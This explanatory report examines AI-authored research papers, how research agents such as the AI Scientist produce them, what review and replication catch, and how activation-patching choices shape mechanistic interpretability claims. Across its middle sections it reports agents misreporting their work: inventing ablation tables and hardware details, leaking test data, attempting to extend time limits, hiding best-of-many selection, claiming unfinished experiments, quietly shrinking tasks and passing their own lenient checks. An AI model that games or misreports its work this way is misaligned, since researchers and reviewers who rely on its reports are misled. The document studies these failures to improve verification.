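# Publishing AI-Authored Research Before Independent Verification: Norms, Credibility and Claims About Mechanisms

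## AI-authored reports, mechanistic claims and the kinds of checking

An AI-authored report is a research report whose experiments, analysis and text come mostly from an AI system, whoever is named as the author. Such reports became practical around 2024, when developers joined language models to software that could run experiments, collect the results and draft a manuscript. They usually come from research agents. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* describes an agent as a system built on a large language model that has a goal and tools for pursuing it, and that plans the steps, carries them out and corrects mistakes along the way. A research agent is one that works this way to conduct experiments.

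Teams often publish AI-authored reports before anyone outside the team has checked them. Researchers did the same long before AI agents existed, but a long paper full of experiments used to be at least weak evidence that somebody had spent months with the data. An agent can now produce such a paper without anyone spending that time.

Results in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, are hard to check. They are claims about causes inside a system with millions of adjustable numbers, and a wrong account can look as neat as a right one.

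### Who did the work and who checked it

Many papers are partly human work and partly AI work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how well AI tools find mistakes planted in papers. Anthropic's model Claude suggested the method, and AI systems did background research, wrote code and evaluated outputs. Litvak is the only human author listed. Litvak acknowledges making only spot checks, and nobody went through all 100 planted mistakes by hand.

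*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sakana AI system that turns a research brief into a task, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments in parallel and writes the manuscript. A researcher can steer it or leave it to run alone. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted one paper that a development version helped produce, with what Lange and colleagues call limited human edits and verification.

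Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system as the main author of each paper and tried to measure how much of the work AI had done. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, asked authors to grade four stages (hypothesis, experiments, analysis, writing) on a scale from A, at least 95% human, to D, at least 95% AI. Of 253 complete submissions, 23.3% were graded D at every stage. Among the 48 accepted papers the share was 14.9%, which the organisers read as a sign that better work had more human input. This is weak evidence, because 14.9% is only about seven papers and the authors estimated the AI's share themselves.

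Research rated as highly autonomous can still involve human judgment. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a paper from the same conference that its team rated 95% autonomous. Humans picked the ideas, prompted the system during the work and toned down overly optimistic claims, so much of the scepticism came from them. In the involvement checklist for *LECTOR* (2025), a paper on software for spaced learning, the human researchers wrote that AI did the data analysis and that they reviewed and verified the results. "Reviewed" can mean anything from glancing at a chart to rerunning the full analysis.

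A paper's byline does not show what checking was done. According to the organisers' website, Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), almost all journals and conferences forbid naming an AI as an author, which gives researchers a reason to hide or play down its part. A paper that names only human authors may therefore contain work that no human examined. Conversely, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generated whole papers, but a named member of the team read many of them to select submissions and checked the code behind them. Having a human co-author does not guarantee even a basic check of the references. At Agents4Science, an automated search found a match for every reference in only about 44% of submissions, though some of the unmatched references may exist, since nobody confirmed each flag by hand.

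Readers need to know who verified what. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that papers state which human is responsible for having verified each contribution by an AI.

### What a mechanistic claim is

A mechanistic claim is a statement that particular internal parts of a model cause a behaviour in a particular way. Researchers sometimes use "mechanistic" for any look inside a model, but Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish a narrow sense, which requires finding causes that lie between the model's input and its output. Testing inputs and outputs alone doesn't qualify, nor does observing that some internal part is active whenever the behaviour occurs. The narrow sense is the useful one for judging credibility, because it commits the author to predicting what happens if someone changes the part in question.

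The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early and modest language model, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This result describes the model's behaviour but doesn't show how it picks the name. It might look for the name that occurs only once, or it might rely on word order.

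GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. At the final "to", a head can copy information from the earlier word "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed that the heads together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Duplicate Token Heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word. S-Inhibition Heads move that information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John". Name Mover Heads then copy "Mary" to the output. These heads and some supporting groups form a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that carries out a given task.

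The main tool for checking whether the circuit is real is ablation, which means disabling a component to see what changes. A related method, activation patching, replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The crude form of ablation sets the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual level. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who and leaves the rest. When they disabled every attention head outside the circuit this way, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance, measured by how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John".

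The account also led to a prediction that if the model works by spotting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

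Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, expecting to break the behaviour, but the score gap fell by only 5%. Other heads that do not ordinarily do this job had taken it over. A researcher or an agent who stopped after that experiment would have measured the drop correctly but wrongly reported that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter.

Besides attention heads, each layer of the model has a block of neurons, simple units that each compute one number. Wang and colleagues mostly left these out of their analysis. Disabling any single block after the first did little harm to the model's ability, but disabling all of them after the first destroyed it. Neurons are hard to make claims about because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and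 the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An author who wrote that the first neuron "detects cats" could give many genuine examples and still be wrong, because it also responds to cars.

### What each kind of check can catch

Suppose a research agent reports that disabling one attention head in a small model cuts the model's success on Mary-and-John sentences from 99% to 60%, and concludes that this head carries the name to the output. The report has four faults. The abstract gives 60% where a table gives 66%. Both figures come from an old version of the script, and the current version yields 85%. Every test sentence names Mary before John. The script disables the head by setting its output to zero, which may disrupt later layers regardless of what the head does.

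In peer review, other researchers assess a submitted paper, usually by reading the text without rerunning the work. A reviewer could notice that the abstract does not match the table, and an expert might object to the zeroing if the text mentions it. Reading the paper would not reveal the outdated script. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, asks reviewers whether a submission is sound and whether evidence supports its claims, but does not require them to read the supplementary material.

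Reviewers miss even errors that are visible on the page. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scholarly publishing, recounts an experiment in which medical reviewers received papers with nine major errors planted in them and found, on average, about three or fewer. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker over 2,500 published machine-learning papers, and it flagged 4.7 objective mistakes per paper. Human readers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they examined, and most of the mistakes were minor. Missing information is even harder to spot. In Litvak's test, the best AI reviewer caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions. If the imaginary report doesn't mention the order of the names, few readers will think to ask about it.

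Reproduction means rerunning a paper's own code on its own data to check the reported numbers. In this case, the rerun gives 85%, which reveals the outdated script. It doesn't reveal the problem with the order of the names, because the same sentences go through the same code. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) points out that a result can be reproducible but meaningless because the experiment was badly set up. Its example comes from metric learning, a technique for judging how similar two items are. Researchers changed several things about older methods at once, then credited the whole improvement to the one change they were promoting. Rerunning their code would confirm every figure without exposing that mistake.

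*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated reviewer that runs code to test numerical claims and fetches cited papers to see whether they support what the text attributes to them. These checks bring review closer to reproduction, though a reviewer's own calculation is not a rerun of the original experiment.

Replication tests the claim again with a new implementation, new data or another model. A replicator who wrote new sentences, some with John first, could find that the imaginary result depends on word order. Something similar happened with the real IOI circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested it on prompts outside the format that Wang and colleagues used to find it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence,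 and in GPT-2 small the circuits fell into two clean groups by the order of the names. This suggests that the single circuit was partly a summary of two, though it doesn't refute the original account.

Replication is slow, and Raff and colleagues call it highly understudied. Its results also need interpreting. A second team that also zeroes the head may see the same misleading drop and report agreement. Teams that use different methods may disagree even if neither made a mistake. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A third study found both partly correct and traced the conflict to differences in method.

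Verification is independent only when the people or systems doing it had no part in the original work and have no stake in its result. An agent that reruns its own script shows only that the script is stable. A second copy of the same AI model may share the first one's assumptions, and it may already have learned the expected answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for example, GPT-5 describes the published IOI circuit from prior knowledge.

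Other authors use these words differently. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) reprints the US National Academies' definitions, which reserve replicability for studies that collect new data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), by the organisers of a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, calls a result robust if it survives a new analysis of the same data. Raff and colleagues count new code, new data or both as replication. This broader usage is more convenient for mechanistic claims, because either new code or new data can expose a fault.

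### How interpretability work reaches its readers

Mechanistic interpretability developed largely outside journals. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the name to Chris Olah, who introduced it in a series of web articles by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. They report that until mid-2023 most of the work appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some in the community argued against publishing at all, fearing it would speed up dangerous capabilities. One result of this separation, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also recounts, was that researchers who had been studying language models by older methods complained that the newcomers overlooked a long record of earlier work, the kind of omission a knowledgeable reviewer points out.

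Researchers in the field have since begun publishing at conferences, but they often first release a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. Wang and colleagues released theirs in November 2022 and published it at a conference the following year. Laboratories also run their own outlets. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists full papers and short monthly notes on the same web page. In one set of notes, *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. A reader who follows a link to a single result can easily miss this request.

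Research published outside a journal can still be checked. Bricken and colleagues published their paper on Anthropic's site with comments from outsiders they had invited. One of them, Neel Nanda, had applied the method to a different model. Nanda wrote that the core results seemed to replicate, but that more than half of the extracted features almost never became active, and nearly all of those were versions of the same feature. Few peer reviewers do as much, although Bricken and colleagues chose who would comment. Outsiders also check work without being invited. The company Goodfire, for example, published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, a test of an Anthropic method, on its own site.

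Such checks are hard to find. Lan and colleagues observe that criticisms, failed replications and small corrections are scattered across forum threads, chat servers, social media and private messages, where they get buried or deleted. Meanwhile, formal reviewers have far more to read. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. Agents can write papers faster than people can examine them.

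Withholding every report until someone has verified it would be a poor remedy, because outsiders can only check what they can see. Nanda could comment on the Anthropic paper because Anthropic had shared early results. Unchecked claims will therefore keep appearing, some with circuit diagrams and ablation tables produced by an AI agent. What should a reader believe when they see such a claim, and what should a conference, preprint server or forum require before publishing it?

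## How AI agents produce a paper, where errors enter and what reviewers catch

How much to trust an unchecked report depends partly on how it was produced. One of the best-documented research agents is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers from Oxford and Vancouver. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One extends working code that people supply, and the other, the template-free version, receives only a broad topic and writes its own code. Both use several models. In the template-free version, OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o inspects the plots and o4-mini reviews the finished paper. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and stronger ones now exist, but later agents follow much the same steps.

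### From idea to manuscript

The system first builds a list of ideas. Its instructions tell the model to behave like an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish something significant. Each idea comes with a hypothesis and a plan, and in the supplied-code version the model also grades its own ideas from 1 to 10. These grades are of little use. In one run that Yamada and colleagues print, the human-supplied starting idea has a 6 for interestingness, and the next eleven ideas, all the model's own, have an 8 or a 9. Ideas also repeat from run to run, and many are too hard for the system to implement correctly.

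The system then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, and discards ideas that resemble published work. The search misses some, so the system can write up an idea that somebody has already explored. When the system later looks for papers to cite, it makes mistakes that a specialist would spot at once. In one manuscript, it credited the LSTM, a network design from 1997, to a 2016 textbook. It also invents references, and some venues now audit for these.

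For each experiment, the model writes a plan and a Python script, and the software runs the script. If the script crashes, the system marks the attempt as buggy and may try to repair it later. But a script can run without crashing and still test something other than the stated idea. Yamada and colleagues found an example in a paper on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The paper proposed a network with two branches, one for overall structure and one that would pick out local detail from an enlarged copy of the input. Because of a coding error, the local branch used only the first two numbers of the enlarged copy. The original input also had two numbers, so in effect the code enlarged nothing, and the experiments did not test the method the paper described.

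The template-free version of the AI Scientist works through four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. Within each stage it explores a branching tree of attempts, each of which can run for up to an hour. A common fault in the experiments is leakage, where a model gets access to the answers it is supposed to predict. On tasks that ask a model to predict the next piece of text, the AI Scientist sometimes wrote code that gave the model access to later text, which made its scores misleadingly high. When experiments exceeded the time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up the code.

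Agents sometimes invent data for experiments they never ran. Early versions of the AI Scientist made up whole tables of ablation results when they had no data. Explicit instructions reduced this, but the system still invented smaller details. The diffusion paper listed V100 chips as its hardware, though the experiments ran on H100s and the agent had no way of knowing which chips were used.

After each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt, and the next stage builds on it. The system moves on from tuning once its code beats the baseline, the ordinary method it is competing with. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the evidence hard to judge, because the reported result is the best of many and a reader who sees only that result can't tell how many there were. The system also reruns experiments with different random seeds, the arbitrary starting values that make two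 training runs differ, and can then report an average. Averaging guards against one lucky run, but it doesn't help if the system chose the design because it had already done well on the same data.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a starker case of reporting only the best run, from InnovationEval, a test by Owen at the research group Epoch AI. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result on each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts contained remarks recognising the practice. Removing the selection that went beyond the task's scope left little of the claimed improvement.

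To write the paper, the model fills in a conference template from its notes and plots. The typical fault at this stage is a conclusion stronger than the result. The diffusion paper listed a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". Yamada and colleagues found that the paper's main numbers matched the logs exactly, but they doubted that the two branches helped for the reason the paper gave. They suspected that the network had become a mixture of experts, a design in which different parts specialise in different inputs, and said that even this would need more investigation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper in which Eulig argues that research agents may defend mechanisms their own data contradict.

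Finally, o4-mini reviews the paper five times under the NeurIPS guidelines, and another call to the model merges the reviews into a verdict. Yamada and colleagues compared such verdicts with real decisions on ICLR papers. On papers from 2025, too recent to be in the model's training data, its accuracy averaged over accepted and rejected papers was 66%. Two human committees that judged the same NeurIPS submissions in 2021 agreed with each other at the same rate. But the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. It also receives only the manuscript, so it cannot detect a leak in the code.

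### What passed peer review

In 2025 the team submitted three papers from the template-free version for peer review at I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR workshop on deep learning ideas that disappointed in practice. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The organisers said that in all likelihood they would have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it. They had decided in advance to withdraw all three because the field had no settled rules for such work.

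One of the three papers passed review at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The main ICLR conference accepted 32%, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for it.

Humans chose the papers but did not edit them. For the successful paper, they picked one of 25 ideas, one of eight experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups. For a paper on detecting crop pests, they picked one of 136 ideas. They looked for a fit with the workshop's theme, code that ran and matched the idea, and clean formatting. Yamada and colleagues correctly point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many worse ones. But the scores reflect the system and the human selection together, and someone who reads an agent's unfiltered output will mostly see papers like those the team rejected.

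The successful paper tested a way to help an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, solve arithmetic expressions that were not in its training data. The method penalised large jumps between the network's representations of neighbouring items. The penalty did not help and sometimes made performance worse. The reviewers appreciated the negative result, but asked for a better explanation of why the penalty was expected to work and for tests on other networks and tasks.

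The team then examined the code and found that the program drew training and test expressions at random from the same source without removing duplicates, so about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The experiment was meant to test unfamiliar problems, but the network had already seen most of them in training, so the negative result is weaker evidence than it seems. Yamada and colleagues print two reviews, and neither mentions the overlap. The team also found that the penalty applied to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network. The paper's wording suggested that it applied to the hidden state, the network's running memory. One reviewer repeats this misreading in the review's summary, then commends the authors for revealing why the penalty failed. The reviewers were judging a four-page paper, and a careful reading of it would not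 have shown the overlap.

Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that each paper takes 15 hours to produce and costs around $140, an estimate from Jeff Clune, one of the developers. Yamada and colleagues give a range of several hours to over 15. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, told the magazine that a graduate student might take a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. This comparison makes the system look slightly more efficient than it is, because getting one paper past the reviewers took many discarded drafts and people to sort them. Even so, the cost is low enough that anyone who wants to submit a hundred papers can.

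Outside critics were unimpressed. Schneider remarked that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a workshop that accepts 70%. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, saw no real novelty in the approach. An independent evaluation of the AI Scientist by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found more serious problems, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise as made-up numerical results and experiments that did not support the manuscripts' conclusions. The developers largely agree with the critics. They advise against taking the papers' scientific content at face value and suggest treating the papers as hints for people to follow up.

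The company Intology announced that a paper by its agent Zochi had passed peer review for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. According to Scientific American, humans verified the results before submission and handled the correspondence with reviewers. Yamada and colleagues, writing about Zochi's work in general, add that people steered its experiments and made the figures by hand, and that Intology presents the process as a collaboration between humans and AI. They built a competing system, so they have a reason to stress the difference between the two. If people confirmed the results first, the ACL acceptance shows that an AI-authored paper can succeed after verification, but it is little evidence about papers that nobody has verified.

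### Carnegie Mellon's two studies

A handful of submissions cannot show how often agents make such mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have investigated this twice. The earlier study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), found four kinds of failure in systems that automate research. The systems chose inappropriate benchmarks (the standard tests used to compare methods), let test data leak into training, misused metrics, and selected results after seeing them. All four can occur before the agent starts writing the paper. A finished paper shows which benchmark the agent used but not which ones it tried and dropped, so the researchers found the faults by examining the full workflow, including code and logs.

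The newer study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), is much larger. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unsolved problems that followed up on their own papers. The problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and required only computation. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of the scientist's requirements. It could use the internet, had no time limit, and could revise its work up to five times.

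Nine models each wrote 15 papers. Four came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), two came from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), and three were open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). Lee and colleagues then asked whether each paper was honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard. None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on honesty alone.

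In 90 submissions, the paper did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had several of these faults. Crude cheating was rare, and only two submissions presented values typed into the code as if the program had computed them.

A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, but a softer rule requiring only 90% of the integrity items would still have failed 104 papers. The results depended more on the model than on the strictness of the grading. GPT-6 Astra passed the strict integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six models never passed. It is therefore important for readers to know which model wrote a report, and the overall failure rate may soon be out of date.

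Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to find out why agents fell short despite having so much time and help. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then based its completeness check on that program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the task without saying so. For any given agent, the time spent had no clear relation to the paper's quality.

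The study didn't run the same checks on human-written papers, so the 114 failures don't show that agents are less reliable than scientists. Human-written papers also contain errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that statcheck, a program that recalculates published statistics, found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it examined. *Science or Slop?* (2026) pairs 390 AI-generated papers with human-written ones on the same research problems. Single measures of how the reasoning connects across a paper identified the AI-generated paper in a pair with up to 90.5% accuracy. This suggests that the two kinds of paper differ in substance as well as wording, but knowing who wrote a paper doesn't establish whether its result is right.

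### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the public files of *Into the Unknown* to check whether the agents had fabricated results, as headlines tend to say. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, of which 211 were claims about results. Of these, 53 lacked support. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six appeared nowhere in the files, though some may have come from other papers or from calculations that the agent never saved.

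The mistakes are easy to make and hard to spot. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files that value was a standard deviation from another run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the new method's. A third reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a step's duration in seconds. The original judge's notes list similar errors in method descriptions, such as a claim of 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320.

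Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly do the work and then report it badly, and that better record-keeping would prevent much of this. Their evidence is good for misreported numbers, though the sample is small and both labellers were on the research team. But 68 papers claimed work that had not been completed, which looks more like invention than bad reporting. The distinction also matters less to readers than to developers, because a baseline's score reported under the new method's name misleads readers as much as an invented one.

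A checker that only searched an agent's files for each reported number would accept 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, since most of them appear somewhere in the files. A language model did better when Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave it the passage and the three closest matches from the files, but it still approved 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers. They also wrote a simple program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. Its certifications were right 92% of the time, but it certified only about a quarter of the claims. Most of the others were fine, so a failed check doesn't prove there is an error.

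All these methods need the agent's files. A conventional reviewer has only the paper, and Litvak's test with planted errors showed that missing information is the hardest thing to notice when reading one. The project behind *FARS* (2026), an automated system that generated 166 papers, asks its reviewers to compare each manuscript with the code, logs and raw output, and to look for eight kinds of integrity failure. MechEvalAgent, a tool for interpretability reports, also runs the code.

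The verdicts in *Into the Unknown* also came from an AI judge and call for some caution. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper, including its own. The scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of their judgments on whether a paper had met its research goal, but only about 64% of those on scientific quality. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions for integrity, and it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open models last, so the ranking looks more reliable than the exact count of 114.

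### How much an unchecked positive result should count

A reader may know only that a report announces a positive result, for example that disabling a certain component lowers a model's accuracy. A standard formula calculates the share of such results that are true from three quantities: the share of tested hypotheses that are true (the prior), the chance that a study detects an effect that exists (power), and the chance that it reports an effect that does not exist (the false-positive rate).

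share true = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

If the prior is 10%, 100 out of 1,000 hypotheses are true. With a power of 0.8, studies detect 80 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also give a positive result by chance. So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are true.

Suppose the agent instead analyses each hypothesis in five ways and reports the best result. If the analyses are independent, the chance that a false hypothesis gives at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%. The 900 false hypotheses then produce about 204 false positives instead of 45. If power stays at 0.8, there are still 80 true positives, so only about 28% of the positive results are true.

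An independent team that repeats each of these 284 studies once, with the same power and false-positive rate, will confirm 64 of the true results and about 10 of the false ones. About 86% of the confirmed results are true, compared with about 8% of those that fail.

The prior makes a large difference, as the same calculation shows for a long shot and for an even bet:

| Prior | One planned analysis | Best of five | Best of five, then one successful replication |
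|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 3% | 36% |
| 10% | 64% | 28% | 86% |
| 50% | 94% | 78% | 98% |

These inputs are conventional illustrations, not figures derived from a real agent's record. An agent that generates hundreds of ideas may well have a lower prior than a specialist who tests one idea after years in the field.

Holding power at 0.8 is a simplification. If each of the five analyses had its own independent 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at least one would almost always succeed, and the share of true results would be 33% instead of 28%. Independence among the analyses matters more. Five analyses of the same data tend to go wrong together, and if they always agreed, trying five would be no worse than trying one and the share would stay at 64%. Real cases fall somewhere in between. On the other hand, an agent need not stop at five. With the best of 24 independent analyses and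 power still at 0.8, the share drops to 11%, barely above the prior. (The AI Scientist's team also chose one write-up from 24, but it did so for working code and tidy presentation, so this figure does not apply to that paper.)

The replication also has to be independent. Rerunning the agent's script leaves the share of true results at 28%. If a second team writes its own code but also tries five analyses and reports the best, a confirmed result is true only about 58% of the time.

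The formula so far covers only chance errors, but most of the faults in this section are mistakes in the work, which can do as much damage. Suppose an agent runs a single honest analysis of each hypothesis, but one study in five has a fault, such as leaked test data, that produces a positive result whether or not the hypothesis is true. The share of positive results that are true is then 28% again, even without any selection. The failure rate from *Into the Unknown* cannot be used directly in this calculation, because many of the faults it counts, such as claiming ten random seeds after running nine, would rarely turn a negative result into a positive one.

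The formula also covers only whether an effect exists, while a mechanistic claim says why it occurs. In the AI Scientist's diffusion paper, the two-branch network did reduce the error on some datasets, but the paper's explanation for this was doubtful. A successful replication would make the improvement more credible without making the explanation any less doubtful.

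## What evidence a claim about a model's internal mechanism needs

Showing that a component matters is easier than showing what it does. To support an explanation, researchers need experiments that would turn out differently if the explanation were wrong. Many of these experiments use a form of activation patching, and their results depend on choices that rarely appear in a paper's abstract.

### How activation patching works

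*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of a model. In the clean run, the model processes an ordinary prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the software saves the components' outputs. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered prompt that has a different correct answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but the software replaces one component's output with the one saved from the clean run. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Mary", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

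The researcher also needs a metric. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. A common metric is the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The effect of component k is then:

effect of k = metric after patching k − metric on the corrupted prompt

Zhang and Nanda divide the patch's effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means the patch restored none of the behaviour and 1 means it restored all of it.

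Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted one and 2.0 after patching a certain attention head. The effect is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. The full gap is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, so the head restores 75% of the behaviour. With another corrupted prompt, the same head restores only 20%:

| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | Before patching | After patching | Restored |
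|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John, the second name | −1.0 | 2.0 | 75% |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John, the first name | −1.0 | −0.2 | 20% |

Both percentages can be right. The answer in the clean sentence is the first name, and this head may mostly carry the answer's position. Patching it into the first corrupted prompt pulls the model towards the first name, "Mary". The answer in the second corrupted prompt is already the first name, so the patch adds little. A researcher who tried only the first prompt might wrongly report that the head stores the name "Mary".

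Activation patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists five ways to alter a sentence about Mary and John, each suited to finding something different. It also gives the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This change locates components that deal with the person but misses any that establish that the answer is a country, because the answer is a country in both prompts.

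### How prompts and metrics change the result

Zhang and Nanda measured how much these choices matter by trying to rediscover the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They patched each head in turn and counted it as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they altered the second "John", they missed most of the three Name Mover Heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they altered "Mary" and the first "John" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

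Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a name, instead of substituting another name. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, to test an influential finding by Meng and colleagues that the model recalls facts mainly in its early and middle layers. The peak effect of patching in those layers was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution. Patching several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done, exaggerated the peak further. With noise, and with probability as the metric, patching the layers together had an effect 40% to 75% higher than the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone.

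Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, though they don't conclude that the original finding is an illusion. On clean Mary-and-John sentences, the Name Mover Heads direct an average of 58% of their attention to "Mary". With noise, they direct nearly equal shares to the two names, 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Substituting a name instead left the heads working normally, with the two names' roles swapped.

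The choice of metric can hide a component. The IOI circuit includes two heads that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda's substitution had reduced the average probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. For one of these heads to count as important, patching it had to lower the probability by at least 0.027. Patching one of the two lowered it by 0.022, so the probability metric missed that head, although the logit difference detected it.

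Changing the metric can also reverse a ranking. In their factual recall experiments with noise, Zhang and Nanda found that the last piece of the subject's name had 1.74 times the effect of the middle pieces when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times their effect when measured by logit difference.

Probabilities distort comparisons because they do not rise in proportion to the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. They prefer the logit difference, as do Zhang and Nanda, but the two opinions are not independent because Nanda co-wrote both papers.

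The logit difference can also improve when a patch only damages the model. In the invented example, if such a patch left the model with no preference between the names, the difference would move from −1.0 to 0. This would count as restoring 25% of the behaviour, though the patch carried no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each answer separately.

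A research agent can try dozens of combinations of prompt, corruption and metric in an afternoon. If it reports only the combination with the neatest chart, readers face the same problem as when a paper runs five analyses and reports only the best one.

### What a full claim must add

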